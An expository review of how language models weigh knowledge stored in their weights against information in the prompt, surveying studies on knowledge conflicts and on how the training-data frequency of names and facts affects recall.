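# Parametric and in-context knowledge in language models: how the frequency of a name in training data affects which one a model uses

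## The two sources of a model's answers

A language model can draw on two sources when it answers a question. Parametric knowledge is the information that training stored in the model's weights, and in-context knowledge is the information in the text supplied with the question. A model can name the capital of Poland from its weights alone, but to report what an unpublished letter says, it needs the letter's text. One proposal is that when both sources are relevant, a model relies more on its weights if the name in the question was common in its training text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, looked for this pattern in 31 models. They found it in 17, but not in some recent ones, including the largest model they tested.

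### What a language model computes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, called a token. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, describe tokens as roughly words, but the vocabulary is limited, so some words need several tokens. For example, "preposterous" might take three. The network turns its input into probabilities using numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

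Pretraining sets the weights. The network predicts each token in a very large body of text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimization procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that came next more probable. Text containing "The capital of Poland is" mostly continues with "Warsaw", so after enough of it the network gives "Warsaw" a high probability. The fact isn't stored as an entry that one could look up or delete. The amount of text differs greatly between models. Fouilhé and colleagues give 300 billion tokens for Pythia, a family of open research models, and 36 trillion for Qwen3, a newer family from China's Alibaba. Most models that the public uses also go through post-training, which makes them follow instructions, reason or behave as their developers intend.

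Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a prompt, the model selects a probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each step computes

p(next token | text so far, θ),

where θ stands for the weights. Both the text and the weights therefore enter every answer. Even copying a word out of the prompt takes weights, because the network acquired the ability to copy during pretraining. The distinction between the two sources concerns where the information in the answer came from.

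Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines parametric knowledge as knowledge that a model acquires in training and encodes in its weights. In-context knowledge, which many papers call contextual knowledge, covers anything in the prompt, including the user's words, earlier turns of a conversation, and documents that a search engine has added.

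### Warsaw or London

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired each country with the capitals of other countries to build 62,992 prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" They call Warsaw, which the model learned in training, the memorized answer, and London, which the prompt supplies, the in-context answer.

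Both answers are available to the model. Pretraining has linked "Poland" and "capital" to "Warsaw", while "London" appears in the prompt, in the kind of sentence the question asks about. The prompt doesn't make clear which answer the user wants, because its opening sentence could be a mistake, a premise for a story or a piece of news. The models that Yu and colleagues tested produced one of the two cities at least 80% of the time, so the task is a fairly clean test of which source prevails.

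The memorized answer is the one the model learned in training, and it can be out of date or may have been wrong from the start.

### Agreement, contradiction and silence

A prompt can match what a model has stored in its weights, contradict it, or contain nothing relevant. Two hypothetical extreme models show what each case can reveal. One recalls facts only from its weights and ignores any statement in the prompt, while the other has no stored facts and only copies from the prompt. Both answer the question about Poland's capital, with a different opening sentence before it each time.

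| Opening sentence | Relation to the weights | Model that only recalls | Model that only copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland is Warsaw. | Agreement | Warsaw | Warsaw |
| The capital of Poland is London. | Contradiction | Warsaw | London |
| Poland lies in Europe. | Silence | Warsaw | No basis for an answer |

When prompt and weights agree, the two models give the same correct answer, so an observer cannot tell from the answer which one produced it. If the model still answers "Warsaw" after the opening sentence is deleted, its weights were sufficient, though the sentence may have contributed to the original answer. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found that models behaved consistently with or without supporting context, and left this case out of their main results. Reading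 tests have the same problem, because a model may correctly answer questions about a passage on a famous person without using the passage.

When the prompt does not contain the answer, a correct response shows that the weights hold the fact or that the model guessed well. Researchers use such questions to find out what a model has stored. Because the prompt offers no rival answer, they cannot tell from these questions which source the model uses when the two disagree.

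A prompt can affect a model's answer even when it doesn't contain that answer. Cheng and colleagues gave models useful but incomplete statements, which had to be combined with a stored fact to answer correctly. In one example, the prompt states that a character called Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of Z-man's native planet. To answer, the model needs the stored fact that the Earth is spherical. On a set of biology questions built this way, adding the statement often made models less likely to answer. Llama 3.1-70B chose the option "unknown" 24% of the time without the statement and 63% of the time with it, even though Cheng and colleagues had first checked that the model could supply the missing fact. OpenAI's o1-preview chose "unknown" less often with the statement (46%) than without it (66%). The experiment shows that a text can suppress recall without contradicting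 anything, but all of the models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

The two imaginary models give different answers only when the prompt contradicts the weights. "Warsaw" then indicates that a model used its weights, and "London" that it used the prompt. This inference holds only if the weights contain the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this by asking the same questions without the false statement. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters (another word for weights) recalled at least 85% of the capitals. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors. When one of these models repeats a false author from the prompt, it has no stored answer to use instead.

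### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

In the Poland prompt, the context contradicts the model's memory. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on such conflicts. It also covers two other kinds, contradictions within the context and contradictions within the model's memory. Conflicts between context and memory have been studied the most, and "knowledge conflict" on its own usually refers to them.

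In a context-context conflict, two parts of the prompt disagree. For example, a search may return an old article and a new one, or an accurate page and a fabricated one. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) presents 5,781 such examples and reports that seven models consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier. Xu and colleagues describe several studies in which models given contradictory passages preferred the one that matched the knowledge stored in their weights.

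Conflicts within a model's memory arise when the training text was inconsistent. A model with such a conflict gives different answers to differently worded versions of the same question. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that additional context gives some control over a conflict between context and memory, whereas a conflict inside the weights originates in the training data. Augenstein separates static facts, which have one correct version, from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. Contradictory memories are more likely for temporal and disputable facts.

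How often a fact appears in a model's training data differs from how consistently the data states it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) calls the first property parametric strength and the second parametric uniqueness. For example, a huge number of sentences may name a country's prime minister, but sentences from different years give different names.

### Four things that "frequency" can mean

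Researchers measure pretraining frequency in at least four ways. They count occurrences of a name, of an entity under all its names, of a name together with a fact, or of the answer. An entity is a particular person, place, organisation or work, and a name is one of the strings that refer to it.

Take an invented singer, Marta Vell, who performs as Nova. Her birthplace is Tolmere, a large city. Journalists nearly always write "Nova", while the few biographies that mention Tolmere use her legal name. "Nova" is also a word for an exploding star. A count of an imaginary training corpus might look like this:

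| What one counts | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| The name "Nova", in any sense | 90,000 |
| The name "Marta Vell" | 400 |
| The singer, under either name | 30,400 |
| "Nova" with the fact that Tolmere is her birthplace | 0 |
| "Marta Vell" with the same fact | 12 |
| The answer, "Tolmere" | 250,000 |

If accuracy depends on how often a name appears in training data, a model should do better with "Where was Nova born?" than with "Where was Marta Vell born?" If accuracy depends on how often the name appears together with the fact, the model should do better with the rarer name, Marta Vell. If accuracy depends on how often the entity appears under any name, the model should do equally well on both questions, because both names refer to the same singer. The frequency of the answer, "Tolmere", is also the same for both questions, but it might make "Tolmere" a likely guess for any singer's birthplace.

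Real models show the same kind of divergence. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked for the same facts under different names. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. For the sportsman José García Castro, it wrongly answered "baseball" under that name, the title of his Wikipedia article, but correctly answered "soccer" under his nickname, Pepillo II. In a preliminary test, 23.7% of such pairs of questions had inconsistent results. A fact can evidently be stored in a model's weights and still be hard to retrieve using a particular name.

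To count how often an entity appears, one has to add up the counts for all its names, so Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, combined "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." In their counts, China occurs 441 million times in the pretraining corpus of OLMo-2, an open model family, and Luxembourg only 6.8 million times. But adding names together does not help when several entities share a name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) calls the two difficulties variability (one entity, many names) and ambiguity (one name, many entities), and gives the example of "Obama", which is ambiguous because it can mean Barack or Michelle. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, illustrate both problems with the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. A search for the full name misses sentences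 that only have "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns sentences about the city.

Counting how often a name appears with a particular fact is even harder than counting the name alone, because a corpus can state the same fact in many ways. Researchers usually count how often the subject and the answer occur near each other as an approximation, but this can be misleading. According to *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022), the place that occurs most often with Barack Obama in the training data it examined is Chicago. Obama wasn't born there, so a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in" with the place that occurs most often with his name will be wrong.

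The size of the frequency effect also depends on what a study counts. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how well a single linear formula approximated the model's step from subject to answer, for instance from a country to its capital. The quality of the approximation had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and answers occurred together, 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone, and 0.59 with the frequency of the answers alone.

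Studies should count the frequency of the answer separately because a model may favor a common answer whatever the question is. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports such a bias in multiple-choice questions. In the Poland prompt, "London" is a very common name, so a study that counted only "Poland" would miss a possible influence on the result. Yu and colleagues separately counted how often the country, the city and the two together appeared.

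### Why the balance matters

Neither source should always take priority. When a fact has changed since training ended, the model should usually follow the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has Argentina stored in its weights as the champion, but a sentence about Spain's victory at the top of the prompt should override this. When the prompt contains a false statement, the weights should take priority instead. Someone may plant the statement in a web page or insert it into the prompt, which security researchers call prompt injection, and a model that accepts every sentence it receives will repeat it.

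Sometimes the wording of the task determines which source a model should use. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* uses a prompt that names David Nutter as the director of the film *Supercock*, while the model's stored answer is Gus Trikonis. The appropriate answer is Nutter if the instruction is "Based on this document" and Trikonis if it is "Based on your own knowledge".

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system adds documents to the prompt before the model answers. The method is largely meant to make up for missing or outdated parametric knowledge, so it fails if the model ignores the documents. According to Augenstein, the documents rarely contradict the model's parametric knowledge. Augenstein's group compared artificial test sets with documents from real searches and found that the artificial sets overstated the impact of conflicts. The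 Poland prompt is therefore better suited to studying how a model weighs its sources than to estimating how often a search assistant will give wrong answers.

Models can answer wrongly about people who share a name even when every document they receive is accurate. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a model receives passages about an inventor and a jazz trombonist, both called George Washington, and answers with facts about the US president. This single example does not show how often models favor the more famous person. A larger test in the paper gave models a passage for each person or thing that shared a name, and counted an answer as correct only if it covered all of them. Qwen1.5-72B scored 96% with one passage at a time and 28% with all the passages together and no warning that they conflicted, while Llama 3 70B fell only from 98% to 84%. Pham and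 colleagues read through Qwen's failures and found that it had often picked one namesake and left out the rest, so a user asking about the trombonist might never learn that the documents mentioned one.

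## Two hypotheses linking the frequency of a name to performance

Two hypotheses, labeled descriptively here, could explain why a model can do better with a common name. The frequency-of-exposure hypothesis is that the more often an entity occurs in pretraining data, the better the model does on tasks involving it, and the more it can draw on its weights. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) argued for this hypothesis in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. The input-sensitivity hypothesis is that performance on the same task changes with how probable the input text is, including the names in it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued for this one in *Embers of Autoregression*.

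### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the frequency-of-exposure hypothesis, a model recalls facts about famous people more reliably because pretraining text mentions them more often, and each repetition of a fact makes the model more likely to reproduce it. The advantage should therefore appear only in tasks that need stored information. If the prompt supplies the fact, or if the name is just a label for someone in a story, the model should do no better with a famous name than with an obscure one. The hypothesis also implies that a contradictory prompt should sway a model less when the entity and its answer often appeared together in training. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) reports a weak correlation of this kind (−0.23) for Pythia-6.9B.

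The input-sensitivity hypothesis is that a model performs better when its input is more like its training text, even if the task needs no information about anyone in the input. For example, a person could reverse the order of the words equally well in "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" A model might do better with the sentence about the bridge, which is more like its training text.

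The frequency of a name is only one part of a text's probability. A sentence of common words in a strange order is improbable, and so is an odd claim about a famous person. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) counts a statement as rare if a language model gives it a low probability. GPT-4's ability to spot incorrect statements was 21% lower for rare statements than for probable ones. This isn't evidence about exposure, because a statement can be improbable even if its entities are very common.

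The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for five changes to a task.

| Change | Frequency of exposure | Input sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an obscure person's birthday instead of a famous person's | Worse | Worse |
| Put the needed fact in the prompt | The gap between famous and obscure people closes | Some gap may remain |
| Use a rare name where the name has no bearing on the answer | No change | Worse |
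| Call the same entity by a rarer name | No change, if the model links the names | Worse |
| State the same fact with its two names in the opposite order | No change | A change, if one order is less probable |

Both hypotheses predict that models will score poorly on the birthdays of obscure people, so a poor score doesn't favor either one. Most of the early evidence for the exposure hypothesis comes from questions of this type.

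### Rare facts in older models

Kandpal and colleagues studied how a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on the number of training documents that could have taught it the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, since such documents often state how the two are connected. To find these documents, they searched 2.1 terabytes of training text with software that matches names to entries in a database. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections. The counts are rough. When they read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

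Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy also rose with model size, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents.

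A correlation like this could arise because questions about obscure subjects are harder for some other reason. To test this, the group trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had originally had few. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training and was slightly weaker overall, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

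The experiment concerns how often a name appears together with a fact. The frequency of the name alone was a poorer guide to accuracy. Across all questions, accuracy correlated with how often the question's entity appeared, but the correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents. Thousands of pages about Dante would apparently not help a model give his birthplace if hardly any mentioned Florence. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that common names predict accuracy because common entities tend to appear alongside more of the other entities that questions ask about.

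Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested a similar idea without using counts from training text. They drew facts of 16 types, such as a person's occupation or a film's director, from the database Wikidata and turned them into PopQA, a test set of about 14,000 questions. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Page views are easy to collect and can be used for models whose training data is secret, but what people read about only approximates what the training text contains.

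The strongest of their ten models, GPT-3 davinci-003, answered 35% of the questions. Its accuracy correlated with popularity at roughly 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%.

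When Mallen and colleagues added a retrieved passage to the prompt, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on those 4,000 questions. For popular subjects, however, adding a passage sometimes caused a large model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. They therefore built a system that retrieves a passage only when the subject's popularity falls below a threshold, and otherwise relies on the model's own knowledge. The system improved performance on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3.

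### Stored facts that newer models fail to recall

A model may answer a question about an obscure subject wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

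To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on at least one task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text, two asking for the club and two asking in reverse for the band. A fact counted as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

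The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. A page's popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the facts it had stored from the most popular fifth, but only 63.3% of those from the least popular.

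Letting the model reason before answering, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, narrowed this gap. Recall rose by 20 points for the least popular facts and 11 points for the most popular ones. In models built for this kind of reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored. Since the questions required no multi-step deduction, Calderon and colleagues argue that the extra text mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored.

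The storage test is easier to pass than the recall test. A model has to pass only one of two tasks rather than four questions, and the preceding text, typically about 100 words long, may help it guess. Storage scores are also so close to 100% that they leave little room for a difference between popular and unpopular facts, so the real gap in storage could be larger than the measured one. These problems are less likely to explain the effect of thinking, which was much greater for facts that had passed the storage test.

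These results call for a change to the frequency-of-exposure hypothesis for large models, where frequent mention seems to make a fact easier to retrieve even if a few mentions are enough to store it. The older account still holds for small models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to store 85% of the facts, while the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%. The facts differ from those in PopQA, and all come from Wikipedia, which developers probably favour as training text, so even the largest models may lack truly obscure facts.

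PopQA and similar tests measure whether a model can produce one particular fact. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) instead asked models to list every fact they could about an entity, then checked the lists against Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the pages support, and coverage (which the paper calls recall) is the share of the pages' facts that the model lists. In one experiment, they divided 600 entities into three groups by how many statements Wikidata has about each.

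| Model | Measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 34% | 34% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 37% | 43% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 35% | 37% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 46% | 43% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 9% | 9% | 9% |

DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular entities by both measures, as the hypothesis predicts. GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular entities, but a larger share of its statements about them were unsupported. Popularity made little difference to Llama 4 Scout's results. The prompt may have caused part of the rise in coverage, because it told the models that very popular subjects might have 50 to 100 facts or more and less popular ones only 5 or 10. A model that followed this guidance would write longer lists about popular entities even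 if it had stored just as much about less popular ones.

How readily a model answers also affects its score, so a low score on rare names can reflect caution as well as missing knowledge. In a separate test, Giordano and Razniewski found that GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 entities in any other category. They suspect that safety training made it less likely to answer questions about people. When they asked about 100 entities that do not exist, GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

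### When the probability of the input matters

McCoy and colleagues derived their predictions from the task that pretraining sets, which is to predict the next word. Given an input, a model trained in this way favours the output with the highest P(output | input). By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Some tasks, such as decoding a simple cipher, have exactly one correct output. P(input | output) should then be zero for every wrong answer, so P(output), the probability of the answer as text regardless of the input, should make no difference. But a trained model only approximates these probabilities, so several answers remain possible, and the model favours the ones that are more probable as text. An answer that is an ordinary sentence therefore has an advantage in almost any task.

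In the formula, the input's probability is the same for every candidate answer, so it cannot favour one over another. It can still matter indirectly, because a model has had less training on rare strings. For example, a model is more likely to have seen the enciphered form of "time" than that of "emit". McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that input probability would matter only when success depends on having seen that particular input before.

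They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks with clear right answers. The high-probability inputs were 100 sentences from a news site. To make less probable inputs, they replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length, then shuffled the result. One task was to encode the sentences in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this and four other tasks.

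| Task | What varied | High probability | Low probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode a sentence in rot-13 | Input | 21% | 11% |
| Give a public figure's birthday | Input (the name) | 99% | 23% |
| Decode a sentence from rot-13 | Output | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | Output | 97% | 53% |
| Form an acronym | Output | 76% | 67% |

In most tasks, the probability of the input made little difference. It had no significant effect on GPT-4 when the model reversed sentences, translated them into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. In counting tasks, the effects were mostly small and went in both directions. Rot-13 allows a direct comparison of input and output, because shifting each letter by 13 places both encodes and decodes the text. With ordinary sentences, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when it had to produce English and 21% when it had to produce cipher text.

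The birthday task is the exception. McCoy and colleagues sorted public figures into four groups by how often C4 mentions their names. GPT-4 gave the correct date for 99% of the people in the most frequently mentioned group and 23% in the least, while GPT-3.5's accuracy ranged from 99% down to 9%. They attribute this to the lack of any rule for deriving a date of birth from a name. A model can reverse a sentence it has never seen, but it has to retrieve a birthday from its weights, which will contain the date only if it appeared often enough in the training text.

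Under this explanation, the birthday result is an effect of exposure. It is technically an effect of input probability, because the name is part of the input, but it arises from what the model had stored about the person. The rot-13 result is better evidence that input probability itself matters, since the answer can be computed by applying a rule. McCoy and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had partly memorized the enciphered forms of common words and did not always apply the rule. If so, sensitivity to input probability in a task that has a rule suggests that the model is using something other than the rule.

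Arithmetic is another task in which a model can compute an answer or remember it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that models' success at mathematical reasoning correlated with how often terms occurred in the training data. If a model always carried out the calculation, it should not do better with common numbers. McCoy and colleagues found a similar effect for the frequency of the answer when they asked two models to count letters or words. They compared numbers that occur at least twice as often as their near neighbours, such as 30, with those neighbours, so that the size of the number could not explain the difference. Both models counted much more accurately when the right answer was the common number.

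In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) used short scenarios to test what happens when a name is irrelevant to the answer, which neither birthdays nor arithmetic shows. In one scenario, a person travels to a country on business and has to complete local forms, and the model must say which official language to use. The answer depends on the country, not on the traveller's name.

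Some of these irrelevant names were invented and did not occur in any of the large text collections the group searched. Replacing them with common names had no consistent effect on accuracy across nine models and five languages. In English prompts, changing the origin of the common names usually changed a model's accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The scenario had a clearer effect. Models generally recalled a fact less well when they had to pick the country out of a story than when the question named it directly.

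All nine models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and the questions needed only one stored fact. Liu and colleagues also did not sort the real names by frequency. Still, they compared very common names with names that a model has probably never seen, which is about as large a contrast as this kind of test allows. An unfamiliar name has more chances to interfere in problems that take several steps of reasoning, so those problems need separate tests.

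### The same fact in both directions

The footballer Diego Maradona had a brother, Raul, who is much less well known. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), by He, He and colleagues, the model OLMo2-13B agreed that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but did not agree that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona, although the two statements contain the same names and express the same fact.

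He and colleagues ran this test on thousands of facts from Wikidata. They used relations that hold in both directions, such as being siblings or married, and searched OLMo's 11-terabyte training corpus to count how often each entity occurred under any of its names. They counted a name as famous if its entity had more than 100,000 mentions. The model had to judge each statement with a single word. The table shows how often OLMo2-32B answered "yes" to the question form.

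| Relation | Mentions of the less famous person | Famous name first | Less famous name first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | Up to 1,000 | 71% | 45% |
| Spouse | 10,000–100,000 | 75% | 66% |
| Sibling | Up to 1,000 | 79% | 68% |
| Sibling | 10,000–100,000 | 84% | 84% |

The difference shrank as the less famous person became better known. When both people had more than 100,000 mentions, the order of the names made no significant difference for any relation. Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, although their training data is not public. Order made little difference for one relation, sharing a border. For the least-mentioned places, the model recognized only about 14% of these facts in either order.

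Entity counts cannot explain the asymmetry. Changing which name comes first in the question does not change how often Diego, Raul, or the two together occur in the training data. The frequency of the answer cannot explain it either, because the answer is "yes" in both cases. Something about the order of the names must make the difference, which is consistent with the input-sensitivity hypothesis.

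Exposure could still be the underlying cause. He et al. suggest that famous people more often appear as the subject of a sentence, and subjects usually come first in English. The training data would then contain more sentences that run from Diego to Raul than from Raul to Diego. Measuring exposure would therefore require counting how often the text states a fact in each direction, not just how many documents mention both people.

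A simpler possibility is that the model answers "yes" more readily when a famous name comes first. The table reports accuracy only on true statements, so this bias would produce the same figures. Testing false statements built from similar pairs of names would show whether the accuracies reflect knowledge of the facts or only this bias.

Calderon and colleagues also compared the two directions, but asked models to produce the missing name. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when asked for the entity that comes second in the Wikipedia text, and 74% when asked for the one that comes first. With thinking, the difference fell from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. This seems to conflict with the Maradona result, where models only had to recognize a fact. But He and colleagues chose pairs with a very large difference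 in fame, while Calderon and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia without selecting for such a difference.

### The same entity under different names

The questions about David Guetta and his pseudonym Jack Back come from RedirectQA, which Nishida and colleagues built using Wikipedia's redirect pages. These pages send readers from an alternative name, such as "NYT", to the main article, "The New York Times". Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, with 30,560 combinations of fact and name.

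Every model sometimes switched between a right and a wrong answer when only the name changed. Small differences in spelling, such as a missing accent, caused the fewest switches. Pseudonyms, birth names and abbreviations caused the most, and initials like "NYT" were especially difficult. Larger models were often more consistent, but none was completely consistent.

The frequency-of-exposure hypothesis, in its simplest form, predicts that accuracy depends on how often the entity occurs under any name. Input sensitivity predicts that the frequency of the particular name in the question matters too. Because the names of famous people also tend to appear often, the two counts are correlated, so Nishida and colleagues calculated partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities vary together after removing the part that a third quantity explains. Here it shows whether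 accuracy is related to the entity's frequency among names that are about equally common, and to the name's frequency among entities that are about equally common.

| Model | Names in the question | Entity's frequency | Name's own frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Article titles | 0.15 | −0.01 |
| Pythia-12B | Alternative names | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Article titles | 0.11 | −0.03 |
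| OLMo 2 32B | Alternative names | 0.07 | 0.11 |

For article titles, which are usually an entity's best-known name, accuracy was related only to the entity's frequency. For alternative names, it was related to the frequency of both the entity and the name. A model trained on a lot of text about David Guetta is thus somewhat more likely to be right about his alias Jack Back, which could not happen if it stored facts separately under each name. But the frequency of the name "Jack Back" also matters, so neither hypothesis alone explains the results for alternative names.

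The correlations are very small. Even the largest in the table, 0.15, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy (0.15² ≈ 0.02). The analysis also left out many of the rarest names, because it could use only names that the counting software had found at least once in the training text. This left 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations for Pythia. If rare names cause the most trouble, the true effect of a name's own frequency may be larger.

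### Other explanations for the frequency effect

Common and rare names differ in ways besides frequency. For example, questions about obscure subjects might be harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human annotators who had answered questions from Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The annotators were most accurate on questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the trend in models. GPT-Neo models also did best on questions about rarer facts when the researchers gave them the right Wikipedia passage.

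The passage experiment also tests input sensitivity. The rare name is still in the prompt after the passage is added, so if unfamiliar names made text harder to process, the models should still have done poorly on questions about them. They did not, which suggests that they had done poorly before because they lacked information. Kandpal and colleagues think that questions about rare entities are easier once the text is available, partly because these questions tend to be simpler. This could hide a small penalty for unfamiliar names.

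Guessing can also distort the results. It raises scores on obscure subjects, so it tends to hide a frequency effect. A model may infer someone's nationality from the form of the name, or answer "red" to any question about a colour. In PopQA, models did well on questions about which country something belongs to, and their accuracy did not depend on the subject's popularity. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to clues in the names.

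Ambiguity would work in the other direction, because a model may confuse an obscure person with a famous namesake. But Nishida and colleagues removed entities with shared names from RedirectQA, and Calderon and colleagues discarded questions with more than one possible answer. Both groups still found that models did worse on rarer or less popular subjects, so shared names cannot be the whole explanation.

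Rare names often take more tokens, so the length of a name might affect performance. RedirectQA gives some evidence against this, since models were more consistent with long versions of names than with initials. But a long version often contains the familiar name, which may explain that result. The passage experiment also helps test the effect of length, because supplying a passage does not shorten the name.

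The retraining experiment best answers all of these objections. Deleting documents about Dante and Florence does not change the question about Dante's birthplace or the length or ambiguity of his name, yet accuracy fell on questions treated this way. Such experiments are rare because they require pretraining a model again, and Merullo and colleagues give this cost as their reason for drawing no causal conclusions from their correlations. The retraining result comes from one fairly small model. Because the deleted documents contained both the subject and the answer, it shows that exposure to the fact matters, but not how much mentions of the name alone contribute.

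The frequency of a name can also be a clue to the answer. Chan and colleagues found that, across 215 countries and territories, the logarithm of area had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the number of mentions in OLMo-2's training data. A model could therefore do fairly well at "Which country is larger?" by choosing the one mentioned more often in its training data, without having stored either area. It would be wrong whenever the smaller country had more mentions.

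## How pretraining builds recall and the use of context

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and in doing so the model learns both to recall facts from its weights and to take them from the prompt. Researchers study how these abilities develop by testing a model repeatedly while it trains, or by training small models on text in which they control every fact. Controlling the text also lets them test whether a name's frequency itself makes facts about it easier to recall.

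### What one encounter with a fact does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed individual facts through training. They continued pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on their usual data, but added 120 passages that GPT-4 had written about things that don't exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars, so the models could not have learned these facts earlier. Forty passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart, and the remaining forty appeared ten times in different wordings.

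After every step, the group measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of a test sentence, such as the name of the leader who reformed Martian politics. Some test sentences came straight from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several of its statements.

The probability rose soon after each encounter and fell again while the model trained on other text. It built up over the ten repetitions because each new encounter came before the previous gain had fully disappeared. The gain was largest for exact sentences and smallest for sentences that combined several statements.

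The larger model gained more from each encounter than the smaller one, but more earlier training did not increase the gain. A version of OLMo-7B that had processed 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per encounter than one that had processed about 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that more data improves a model's knowledge mainly because it covers more facts and repeats them more often, not because the model learns them faster.

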